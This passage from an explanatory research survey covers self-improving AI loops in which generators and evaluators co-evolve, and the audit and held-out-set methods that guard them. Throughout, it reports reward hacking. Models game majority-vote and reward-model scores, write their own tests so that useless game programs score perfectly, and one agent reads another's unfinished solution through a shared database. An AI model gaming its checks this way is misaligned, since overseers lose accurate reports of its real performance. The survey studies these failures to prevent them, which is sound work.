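The reward formula may be another reason. Suppose the generator has learned to convince the evaluator, so that on an ordinary problem the probability of "Yes" ranges only from 0.95 to 0.99. The logarithms differ by about 0.04. On a problem with the reference answer in the prompt, the evaluator might give 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, and the logarithms would differ by 4.6. The method subtracts the average reward for the problem but does not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences carry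 over into the update. One problem with a known answer could then count for as much as a hundred without. An update covers 96 prompts, so 1% is about one prompt per update. If this explanation is right, 1% might be too little for a system that standardises its rewards, as RLAnything does.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures with two other rewards that need no outside information. The first, a majority vote, compares 16 answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one, so a generator can maximise it by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. The second rewards the model's confidence in its own words. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on science questions, the majority-vote reward spiked and performance then fell, while the confidence reward caused training to collapse completely. A 3-billion-parameter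 Llama model got worse at mathematics with both rewards, even as the rewards rose. The only models that partly held up were those already specialised in mathematics.

### Agents that write their own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that never changes a model's weights. A language model improves a program that plays an Atari game. In each of ten rounds, the model can rewrite both the program and the tests used to evaluate it, while the game stays fixed. Guo and colleagues measured the program's real performance in runs that the model never saw.

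The GPT-5.5 results show how far the two measures can diverge. The self-score is the program's score, from 0 to 1, on the model's own tests.

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5's program | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
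| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Six of the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested ended with Pong programs that lost every point, for a score of −21. The models' self-scores were between 0.83 and 1.00.

A poor final score shows that the tests could not distinguish a useless program from a good one. It does not prove that the loop made the program worse, since even random play loses nearly every point in Pong. Guo and colleagues also report that weaker models often overwrote strategies that had worked, while their tests remained easy to pass.

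To find out why the tests failed, they used Breakout to compare several rules for accepting a new version. The table shows final scores averaged over six models, with three runs each.

| Rule for accepting a new version | Average Breakout score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
| The model may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one on the model's tests | 6.1 |
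| The model's tests decide, and a rejected version is rolled back | 9.6 (five models) |
| Hidden runs decide, and the model learns only "accept" or "reject" | 21.5 |
| Hidden runs decide, and the model sees the scores | 15.4 |

Forbidding the model to loosen its tests, which it may have been doing, did not help. Rollback alone did not help either, since the same five models averaged 9.8 without rollback. Scores more than doubled only when the decision depended on runs that the model did not control. However, individual results vary a great deal. One model averaged 35.1 over three runs, with a half-range of 26.0.

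The hidden runs helped by blocking bad versions, not by making the self-scores more informative. The self-scores still ended between 0.86 and 1.00.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that cites this work, describes related failures in other systems. In one, a model that set tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In another, model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. The survey also warns that graders can become more permissive without any gain in capability.

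### DUET's generator and grader

DUET is probably the best-documented success. It revises the instructions of its generator and grader in turn. A separate update agent reads the grader's critique, opens the generator's spreadsheet or log, searches the web for good practice, and rewrites a few passages of the instructions. These revisions use no reference answers, although a small labelled validation set is normally used to choose which versions to keep and when to stop.

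Gao and colleagues tested DUET with Claude Opus 4.8 on financial research, customer service and two sets of spreadsheet tasks, averaging three runs on each. For comparison, they ran two methods that improve the generator while keeping the grader fixed. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Generator before | Better fixed-grader method | Generator with DUET | Grader before | Grader with DUET |
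|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| GDPval (professional spreadsheets) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 | 78.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The generator's scores come from each benchmark's own evaluator, which DUET can't change. The grader's figures show how often it gave the higher score to the better of two outputs, with a tie counting as half. The labels for which output was better also came from the benchmarks' evaluators, and no human checked them. Gao and colleagues deliberately made some of the pairs misleading. In the financial pairs, for example, the worse answer always has more citations.

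They also ran DUET on GDPval for a fixed 50 rounds without the validation set and kept the final generator and grader. The generator scored 53.1%, slightly above the 52.2% with validation. The grader reached 74.0%, below the 78.5% with validation but above its initial 68.4%. The generator's improvement therefore did not depend on validation labels, at least on this benchmark. With only 49 test tasks and 34 grader pairs, the comparison can't detect small effects.

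It is less clear whether a better grader leads to a better generator. On the financial benchmark, when Gao and colleagues selected training tasks in a fixed rotation instead of favouring those whose scores were changing, the grader fell to 62.7%, worse than before training, but the generator still reached 95.9%. When they removed the limit on the size of each revision, the grader scored 67.2% and the generator 95.7%.

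With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the generator and grader also improved separately. On τ²-Bench, the generator rose from 83.3% to 89.6% while the grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader rose from 45.0% to 55.0% while the generator gained less than a point.

One possible explanation is that the update agent does much of the evaluating itself. It is instructed to check the grader's report against the actual work, so it can learn from a mistake the grader missed. Gao and colleagues did not test a version in which the update agent sees only the grader's report.

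The evidence that a changing generator helps the grader is somewhat better. Training only the grader on the financial benchmark raised its agreement from 67.9% to 68.8%, while letting the generator change as well raised it to 75.0%. A changing generator presumably gives the grader new kinds of mistakes to learn from.

### Checking the work before judging it

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts within a single task and starts afresh on the next. It revises the instructions, checklists and reusable procedures of both the generator and the evaluator. The model weights, the task's requirements and the instructions for selecting outputs and reviewing changes stay fixed. The loop uses no benchmark scores or reference answers.

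The evaluator uses tools to inspect the generator's work. In one example, the generator has to prepare a budget workbook. The first evaluator reads only the labels and headers, which look right. A revised evaluator reads the expense and revenue cells, and the system recomputes the totals from them.

After two initial attempts, the generator makes two more each round, one with its current instructions and one with a proposed revision. The current evaluator and a proposed replacement then inspect the same outputs. A reviewer compares the two evaluators' reports twice, in opposite orders, and the replacement takes over only if it wins both times. The system adopts the generator's revised instructions only if the output they produced is selected and wins its comparisons in both orders.

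Lin and colleagues ran three rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including the initial attempts, for a total of six attempts per task. The benchmarks cover office workflows (AutomationBench), banking conversations (τ³ Banking) and professional documents (133 tasks from GDPval). The first two columns are pass rates, and the third is the average score on official rubrics, all in percent.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
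|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Verify by Doing without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| Verify by Doing without evaluator updates | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Search guided by benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

On AutomationBench, the full system beat a single attempt by 14.7 points, but making six attempts and choosing one was enough to gain 8.9 of those points. Updating the evaluator added 1.6 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (almost 2 points), although the effect was positive on all three benchmarks. An adaptation of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labelled anchor reached 33.7%. The search in the last row chooses its outputs using the same benchmark scores it is then evaluated on, so it is closer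 to an upper bound than to a competing method.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the evaluator improved. Lin and colleagues took six existing outputs for each AutomationBench task and had the initial and final evaluators each pick the best one. The final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often. Since both chose from the same outputs, a better generator can't explain the difference.

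The evaluator still made mistakes. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. Of the accepted changes to the generator that measurably affected output quality, 22.4% lowered it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the generator, evaluator and reviewer may misread evidence in the same way, and that they have not tested adaptation over longer periods.

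### Penalties that follow the generator

Another approach leaves a flawed reward model in place and corrects its effects during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the generator's recent responses and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty to a list each time, and the system drops penalties that the sampled responses no longer trigger. A second language model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

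r = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The generator and the list change, while the reward model and the two language models stay fixed. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling conversations and, separately, on short stories, then measured quality on outside benchmarks.

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Final score |
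|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (MindEval) | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, its score rose throughout while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, which is a familiar pattern. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, the reward model's scores were lower but the benchmark scores were higher.

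GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged these MindEval scores, so the generator might simply have learned to produce what GLM 5.2 scores highly. Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges, and the advantage remained. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the final score was 3.54 without the penalties and 4.06 with them.

They also tried to repair the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which the worse response showed one of the bad habits, added them to roughly 30,000 original pairs, and trained a new reward model. A generator trained on the new model exploited it too, mostly through different habits. Similarly, penalising length produced overconfident answers in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

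The way Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred responses for the new pairs may have limited the repair. To make sure these responses were good, they took them from those that the old reward model had scored in the top quarter. The new model therefore learned some of the old one's preferences, including any faults that nobody had listed yet. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Fresh human judgments might have worked better, so the experiment is weak evidence against retraining in general. It also tested only one round of retraining, not the repeated refreshes discussed in the reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues.

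### How close self-training comes to true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared a model's own judgments with true labels. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, and puzzles with more people are harder.

Qi and colleagues had a Gemma model write several solutions to each puzzle and then judge each one repeatedly. Solutions that the model judged correct most of the time became preferred examples, and those it judged wrong most of the time became rejected ones. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with true labels in place of the model's votes. When training ran for several stages, each new model judged its own solutions, so the generator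 and the evaluator changed together. The test puzzles and the program that checked them stayed fixed.

The 4-billion-parameter model began at 31.0% accuracy. One stage of training on its own labels raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% after one stage on true labels. Qi and colleagues then tried two stages, the first on puzzles with two or three people and the second on puzzles with four or five.

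| Labels in the first stage | Labels in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The model's own | 44.8% |
| True | The model's own | 48.0% |
| The model's own | True | 53.3% |
| True | True | 53.3% |

Using the model's own labels in the first stage did no harm if the second stage used true ones. True labels in the first stage helped less, because the second stage then had to rely on the model's judgment of harder puzzles. In this experiment, someone with true labels for only one stage would have done best to use them in the second.

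Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points between self-training and training on true labels. The 13-point figure compares one stage of self-training with two stages of training on true labels. With equal numbers of stages, the gap is 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two.

With a 12-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared. The model revised its solutions in response to its own criticism, trained on the improved versions and reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for true labels. The comparison slightly favours self-training because training with true labels did not include revision. The same method did not help a 1-billion-parameter model, which stayed at 7.8%, while true labels raised it to 12.5%.

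This training never caused a collapse like the one in Rentschler and Roberts' long run, but it lasted at most three stages. The model seems mainly to have become more consistent. Its accuracy on a single attempt improved, but its chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 attempts hardly changed.

Gains were also smaller on broader mathematics. After the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 general reasoning prompts, its score on one standard test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect the model can't judge open-ended solutions reliably, but say they can't separate this effect from that of differences in the training prompts.

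### Training length, outside truth and new evidence

The length of training clearly matters within a single set-up. Rentschler and Roberts would have reported a success if they had stopped when accuracy passed 90%, and the reward model in Baldo and colleagues' experiments also helped before it did harm. Early stopping therefore works if someone monitors an outside measure of quality, since the reward does not show when quality starts to fall.

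It is less clear whether run length explains the differences between studies. Verify by Doing ran for only three rounds, which may have been too short for a collapse. DUET's 50 rounds without validation gave each component 25 updates, most of which changed only a few passages of text. A long run of weight updates gives a generator far more opportunity to find and refine an exploit. But Guo and colleagues' agents produced useless programs with excellent self-scores in ten rounds, so a short loop is not necessarily safe.

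The value of outside information has the strongest experimental support. Three of the studies changed the source of the judgments while keeping most other things the same, and outside information improved the results each time. Rentschler and Roberts added reference answers, Guo and colleagues replaced the model's tests with hidden runs, and Qi and colleagues replaced the model's votes with true labels. The amount needed probably varies a great deal, and 1% may be enough only because a reference answer makes a school mathematics problem very easy to mark.

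Outside labels help only with what they measure. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the generator each problem with its correct answer during training, but with a random answer during testing. A model trained to match the reference answers learned to defend whatever answer it was given. A model trained on an evaluator's judgment of whether its reasoning followed logically from the question reached over 80% accuracy, even though that evaluator's reward did not require a correct final answer.

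The third possible explanation is that an evaluator needs to gather evidence of its own. Guo and colleagues prove a limit that helps to explain why. Suppose a rule decides whether to accept a new version using only what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that it rejects a version that is no worse than the old one, and β the chance that it accepts one that is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the visible evidence is distributed in the two cases. It is 0 if good and bad versions look identical and 1 if the evidence always separates them. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one is 40% or higher. A cleverer rule can't get around this without better evidence.

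Four evaluators may have done no better than one in Rentschler and Roberts' long run because all four read the same persuasive text. Lin and colleagues tested the value of new evidence more directly by preventing the evaluator from making new inspections. Scores fell by 2.7 points on AutomationBench, 3.5 on τ³ Banking and 1.9 on GDPval. Each drop was larger than the one from freezing the evaluator's instructions, although the differences are again small compared with the variation between runs.

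Inspection may explain why DUET and Verify by Doing avoided the failures seen elsewhere, but this is still only an inference. Both also use much stronger models than the 4-billion-parameter one that marked its own mathematics, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that larger models learn better from their own judgments. A direct test would repeat Rentschler and Roberts' long run with an evaluator that can check each step with a calculator but never sees a reference answer.

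## Dividing outcomes between training and audit

To help keep a feedback loop from confirming its own errors, a company can train the generator on some outcomes and the reward model on others, then measure progress on outcomes that neither was trained on. This prevents memorisation, in which a model does well on a task because its training data included the answer, and leakage, in which information about a test reaches the model indirectly. But if one faulty verifier labelled all the outcomes, every set contains its error.

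Suppose 80% of the coding assistant's bill-splitting programs are correct, 20% drop the remainder, and the tests use only sums that divide evenly. Every program passes, so an audit with these tests will show 100% accuracy whether it covers 100 new programs or 10,000. The larger audit measures the pass rate more precisely, but the pass rate is 20 percentage points higher than the true accuracy. To find the error, someone has to label the programs differently, for example by running them on sums that don't divide evenly and checking that the shares add up to the total. *Sample separation* means using different outcomes for different purposes, and *source separation* means getting labels from different verifiers.

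*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an audit of a model that writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments with DPO. A hidden check compares each final answer with an independently sourced solution that never appears in a prompt or in training. The main measure is the judge's pass rate minus the accuracy found by the hidden check. In the paper, a rise in the pass rate without a rise in accuracy counts as over-reporting by the judge. That interpretation is usually right, but an exact-match check can reject correct answers in unusual formats, as Cooper's rule-based checker did, so the gap would also widen if the generator drifted toward such formats.

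Separate samples are still necessary, because a loop can overfit even when every label is correct. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test in which a question-answering agent used the same 20 questions to suggest changes to itself and to decide which changes to keep. The average gain on those questions reached 24.44 points and diverged from the gain on 100 separate test questions.

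Leaks can also come through channels that nobody thought of as data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The paper recommends blocking such access instead of telling agents to avoid it.

### DecoEvo: separate questions and separate goals

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the components' goals as well as their data. Its system answers open-ended questions that have no unit tests, such as requests for medical advice. The generator, called the solver, follows a page of written strategies called a skill. A rubric writer follows its own skill to produce criteria for each question, and a judge applies them. One frozen language model plays every role, so only the two skills change.

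The judge gives an answer a value eᵢ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and each criterion is worth wᵢ points. The answer's score is

S = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for a warning about drug interactions. An accurate, clear answer with no warning gets 8 out of 10. If the rubric writer drops the warning criterion, the same answer gets 8 out of 8. Rewarding the rubric writer for raising scores would encourage this change.

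DecoEvo therefore requires updates to the rubric writer to be *score-decoupled*. Let J(s, g) be the average score of a generator with skill s under rubrics from a writer with skill g. When the system proposes or accepts a new rubric-writing skill g′, it may not use J(s, g), J(s, g′) or their difference as its objective. It may still use individual scores to find pairs of answers that the rubric fails to tell apart.

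Four separate pools of questions support the updates:

| Pool | What the system uses it for |
|---|---|
| Training | Finding mistakes in the generator's answers and proposing changes to its skill |
| Probe | Finding faults in the rubrics and proposing changes to the rubric writer's skill |
| Generator gate | Accepting or rejecting the generator's new skill |
| Rubric gate | Accepting or rejecting the rubric writer's new skill |

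In the inner loop, the generator answers training questions, and the model rewrites the generator's skill to address the failures the judge reports. The new skill replaces the old one only if it scores higher by a set margin on the generator-gate questions. The same saved rubrics apply to both versions, so an easier rubric can't explain the difference in scores.

After a fixed number of these steps, or sooner if several proposals in a row fail, the system runs two audits of the rubrics for the probe questions. In the first, an auditor sees a question, its rubric and a general description of the task, and reports what the rubric leaves out. In the second, the generator writes several answers, and the system selects pairs with nearly equal scores. The auditor chooses the better answer in each pair before seeing the rubric, then explains why the rubric didn't capture the difference.

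The model condenses these findings into general advice and rewrites the rubric writer's skill. On the rubric-gate questions, the system measures how complete the auditor finds the new rubrics and how often they clearly favour the auditor's preferred answer. At least one measure must improve by a set margin, and neither may fall by more than a small tolerance.

Chen and colleagues tested DecoEvo on five benchmarks with three language models. They computed the final scores with each benchmark's official grader and rubrics, which the loop never used. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

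| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Generator improves, rubric writer fixed | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Both improve, score-coupled | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Both improve, DecoEvo | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

The score-coupled version used the same pools, audits and procedure for proposing changes as DecoEvo, but it accepted new rubric-writing skills based on the generator's average score. It did worse than a fixed rubric writer in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse than no optimisation in seven. Both versions divided the questions the same way, so sample separation alone did not prevent the failure. On a set of questions that no update used, the score-coupled generator still averaged 89.1 under its own rubrics at the end of training, although its score under the official rubrics had peaked and then declined.

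Further tests on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, show which parts of DecoEvo mattered. These scores are for GPT-4o.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric writer | 41.7 |
| Fixed rubric writer, with about as much computation as DecoEvo | 42.1 |
| Audit findings go directly to the generator | 43.7 |
| DecoEvo without the rubric gate | 42.4 |
| DecoEvo without the audit of close pairs | 43.2 |
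| DecoEvo without the audit for missing criteria | 43.6 |
| DecoEvo with an auditor who sees the rubric first | 44.0 |
| DecoEvo | 45.3 |

The rubric gate, which checks a proposal on questions other than the ones that prompted it, was the most valuable single part of DecoEvo. Removing it eliminated 2.9 of the 3.6 points that DecoEvo gained over a fixed rubric writer, more than removing either audit did. Sending the audit findings straight to the generator produced 2.0 of the 3.6 points, so more than half of the gain may come from better feedback on the answers rather than from better rubrics.

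The rubrics did improve, though. DecoEvo's rubrics covered 51.4% of the official criteria on HealthBench, compared with 37.8% for a fixed rubric writer and 32.1% for the score-coupled version. The share of generated criteria that matched an official one also rose, so DecoEvo was not simply writing longer lists.

DecoEvo has little source separation during training because the same model writes the answers and the rubrics, applies the rubrics and audits them. It could therefore miss the same medical risk in all four roles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested different models in different roles.

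### Double Ratchet: ten reference items and an unread anchor

DecoEvo trains without any official rubrics, but a small amount of reference data can also be very useful. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a loop that improves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. A search tries different combinations and favours those that agree with a reference set of ten items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. Double Ratchet then audits the metric on an anchor held out from the search.

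A large search can easily find a detector that matches ten items by luck. If each item has a yes-or-no label, a detector that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Among 1,000 such detectors, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Checking against an anchor outside the search can expose these lucky matches, as long as the developers don't keep searching until a detector passes that check too.

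Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on code generation, database queries and report writing. On held-out tasks, its learned metric kept 88% to 110% of the gain that the same skill loop achieved when guided by ground truth or the best available rubric. Figures above 100% could reflect chance, or faults in the rubric where no ground truth existed, so they do not show that the learned metric was more accurate than the truth.

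When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor-based safeguards, the metric no longer detected anything useful. Removing the rules for revising and retiring components did not have this effect.

A simple test can catch some vacuous metrics. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends scoring an agent that does nothing and rejecting any metric on which a real agent fails to score higher. In one project that converted database code from one system to another, an empty output beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to then. One metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code and counted two empty results as a perfect match. The original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases, so an empty output got a perfect score on those 11.

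The report-writing experiment also showed the limits of the learned metric. The agent began to game the report rubric through its skills, and an independent judge caught the problem. Adding one detector fixed it, and the correction came from a new source of judgments rather than more samples. A task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs it could decide.

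### Held-out tasks for a robot arm

Yang and Xu (*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, 2026) hold out whole types of task. A frozen language model controls a simulated robot arm, and the improvement procedure rewrites the rules and facts in the model's instructions. After each attempt, a checker uses the simulator's true state to determine whether the task succeeded. The agent may make at most 14 requests to the model per task, so many failures come from reaching that limit.

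| Set | Tasks | What uses the results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 | The model that proposes new instructions |
| Validation | 24 | The rule that accepts or rejects them |
| Meta-validation | 24 | A separate loop that revises the improvement method |
| Evaluator set | 33 | The experimenters |
| Final set | 33 | The experimenters |

The training, validation and meta-validation sets use the same six types of task. The evaluator and final sets use eleven other types, which combine the same basic moves in different orders. Memorising the steps for sorting cubes would therefore help an agent little in rebuilding a tower.

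With the original instructions and three attempts at each task, 42 of 99 attempts passed on the evaluator set and 33 of 99 on the final set. Five runs with later versions of the procedure gained 18 to 42 passes on the evaluator set. The three runs that Yang and Xu also tested on the final set gained 38 to 40 passes there.

A simpler method that kept every proposed change shows why the held-out tasks were needed. In its third round, the training pass rate rose again, to 15 of 24, while the evaluator score halved. Its instructions had begun to name particular training tasks and include numbers from specific scenes.

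The validation set alone could not have supported these claims. Yang and Xu estimate that a change with no real effect would meet the required improvement about 28% of the time. If four such changes were tried independently, the chance of accepting at least one would be 73%. They accepted this risk because they used the validation set only to decide which changes to keep, and measured the result on the held-out sets.

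The improvement procedure was never given the held-out results, but the experimenters saw them. They redesigned the procedure after seeing the first version's evaluator scores, and again after seeing the second version's evaluator scores and one of its final-set results. They then froze the procedure and made six new runs. Four of these gained 24 to 42 passes on the evaluator set and 25 to 48 on the final set. The other two kept the original instructions.

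The new runs make it unlikely that the gains came from luck in a particular run. They used the same 66 tasks as before, so they can't fully rule out a design that happens to suit those tasks. But the experimenters had seen only a few results from these tasks, so it is hard to explain gains of this size by overfitting alone.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives a fair estimate when the system being tested does not depend on it. Once developers use its scores to decide what to try next, later systems depend on the set, even if no model trains on it.

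Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list will typically score about 54% by luck. If the person then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 lists, the combined list will score about 60% on the test, but only 50% on new questions. With 500 lists, the best one will score about 55% and the combination about 71%. This works even if the only feedback is whether each list scored above or below 50%.

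*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, shows that if someone chooses k models in advance and tests them on n examples, the error in the scores grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n). When each choice can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee worsens exponentially faster with k. In the example of random answers, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n).

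Ordinary developers do not try to fool their own tests, and the damage in practice is often much smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which researchers built new versions of old, heavily used benchmarks and found that most improvements carried over. But its own experiments show that stronger pressure can produce overfitting. When research agents had access to validation data and were told to maximise the validation score above all else, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

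Some automated loops use a single evaluation set for several purposes. *MAGNET* (2026), a system that trains specialised models, uses one to find errors, select models and decide when to stop. The paper warns about this reuse and recommends a separate test set for final results.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for safely reusing a held-out set. The analyst has access to the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each model, Thresholdout compares the average score on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the held-out score was close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one unit from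 a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, for example, if a model scores 70% in training and 68% on the held-out set, the analyst sees a score of 70%. If the held-out score is 60%, the analyst sees about 60%, which uses up one of a limited number of answers based on the held-out set.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was correct to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment,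 20 of the attributes were correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst does not overfit too often. The guarantee is less useful at realistic sizes. The constants in the theorem require about 1.4 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one overfitted model. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and note that they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

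Thresholdout also needs a small change for a training loop. A generator often scores much higher on tasks it has trained on, so comparing training scores with held-out scores could use up the budget quickly. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so a company could compare scores on the sealed audit set with scores on its everyday evaluation set.

Another result from the same paper limits wear by counting the feedback that developers could have received. If there are N possible histories of feedback, the chance of a misleading result is at most N times what it would be for a system chosen in advance. Suppose a company makes 50 accept-or-reject decisions using a sealed set of 1,000 tasks and then measures the final system on the same set. A standard inequality gives these worst-case margins at 95% confidence:

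| Earlier use of the sealed set | Possible histories | Margin on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 50 decisions, at most 5 acceptances | 2.4 million | 9.6 points |
| 50 decisions, any number of acceptances | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13.8 points |

Accepting changes rarely therefore preserves more of the set's value. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of accounting. Its method tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, and it allows for every possible history of decisions. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Breakout, agents that were told only the decision also finished with better programs than agents that saw the scores.

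Keeping one measure out of all decisions helps. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) uses three measures for an automated research agent. The agent optimises the first directly. Every ten rounds, the second can trigger a return to an earlier version, with a notice that contains no scores. These returns happened 2.7 times per run on average, so the paper classes the second measure as validation rather than a fully held-out test. The researchers compute the third measure once per run, and nothing in the loop uses it.

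### Random audits of unchecked outputs

Dividing outcomes does not help with outputs that nobody checked. In the earlier example of selective checking, programs that use recursion succeed 70% of the time, but the reward model predicts 40%, so the company never reviews them. Splitting the reviewed programs into training and audit sets would leave both sets without any recursive programs.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the low-scoring programs as well. If n random checks find a success rate p, the standard error is

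√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.7, a standard error of 5 points requires 0.21/0.0025 = 84 checks. The 95% interval then runs from about 60% to 80%, well above the 40% prediction and the company's 50% cut-off. The reward model then trains on evidence that its estimate was too low.

Five batches contain 4,000 programs that use loops and 1,000 that use recursion. The company now ignores the recursive programs and would audit 84 of them, or 8.4%. To estimate overall accuracy, it has to give each audited program a weight of 1,000/84, or about 11.9, because each represents that many recursive programs. With 2,400 successes among the loop programs and about 700 among the recursive ones, the estimate is 62%. Adding the 84 audits to the other results without weights would give slightly over 60%, because the recursive programs would count for too little.

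These numbers assume that all the low-scoring programs use recursion. If only one in five did, the company would need about 420 random checks to get 84 recursive programs, unless it could identify them and sample them separately. The audited programs must also be drawn at random. If reviewers pick the programs that look most promising, the checking becomes selective again.

### A division of 10,000 outcomes

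Suppose the company has 10,000 verified outcomes, each from a different task, and divides them at random. It gives 6,000 to the generator, 2,000 to the reward model and 1,000 to the evaluation protocol, and keeps the remaining 1,000 as a *sealed audit set*, which it must not use for any update. The company uses the protocol's outcomes to guide its monthly decisions and opens the sealed set only occasionally.

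If the sealed set shows an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. This is enough to notice an error rate that has doubled, but not one that has risen from 10% to 11%. A margin of 1 point would require about 3,500 outcomes. Rare faults are harder still, since a fault in one program out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sealed set at all.

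Dividing the outcomes leaves each component with fewer to learn from. How much this matters depends on how quickly the component's errors fall as the number of outcomes, n, grows. In simple statistical estimation, the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. The last column shows a system that gains much less from extra data, with errors proportional to n^(−0.1).

| Component | Outcomes if shared | Outcomes if divided | Increase in error, 1/√n | Increase in error, n^(−0.1) |
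|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 10,000 | 6,000 | 29% | 5% |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 2,000 | 124% | 17% |

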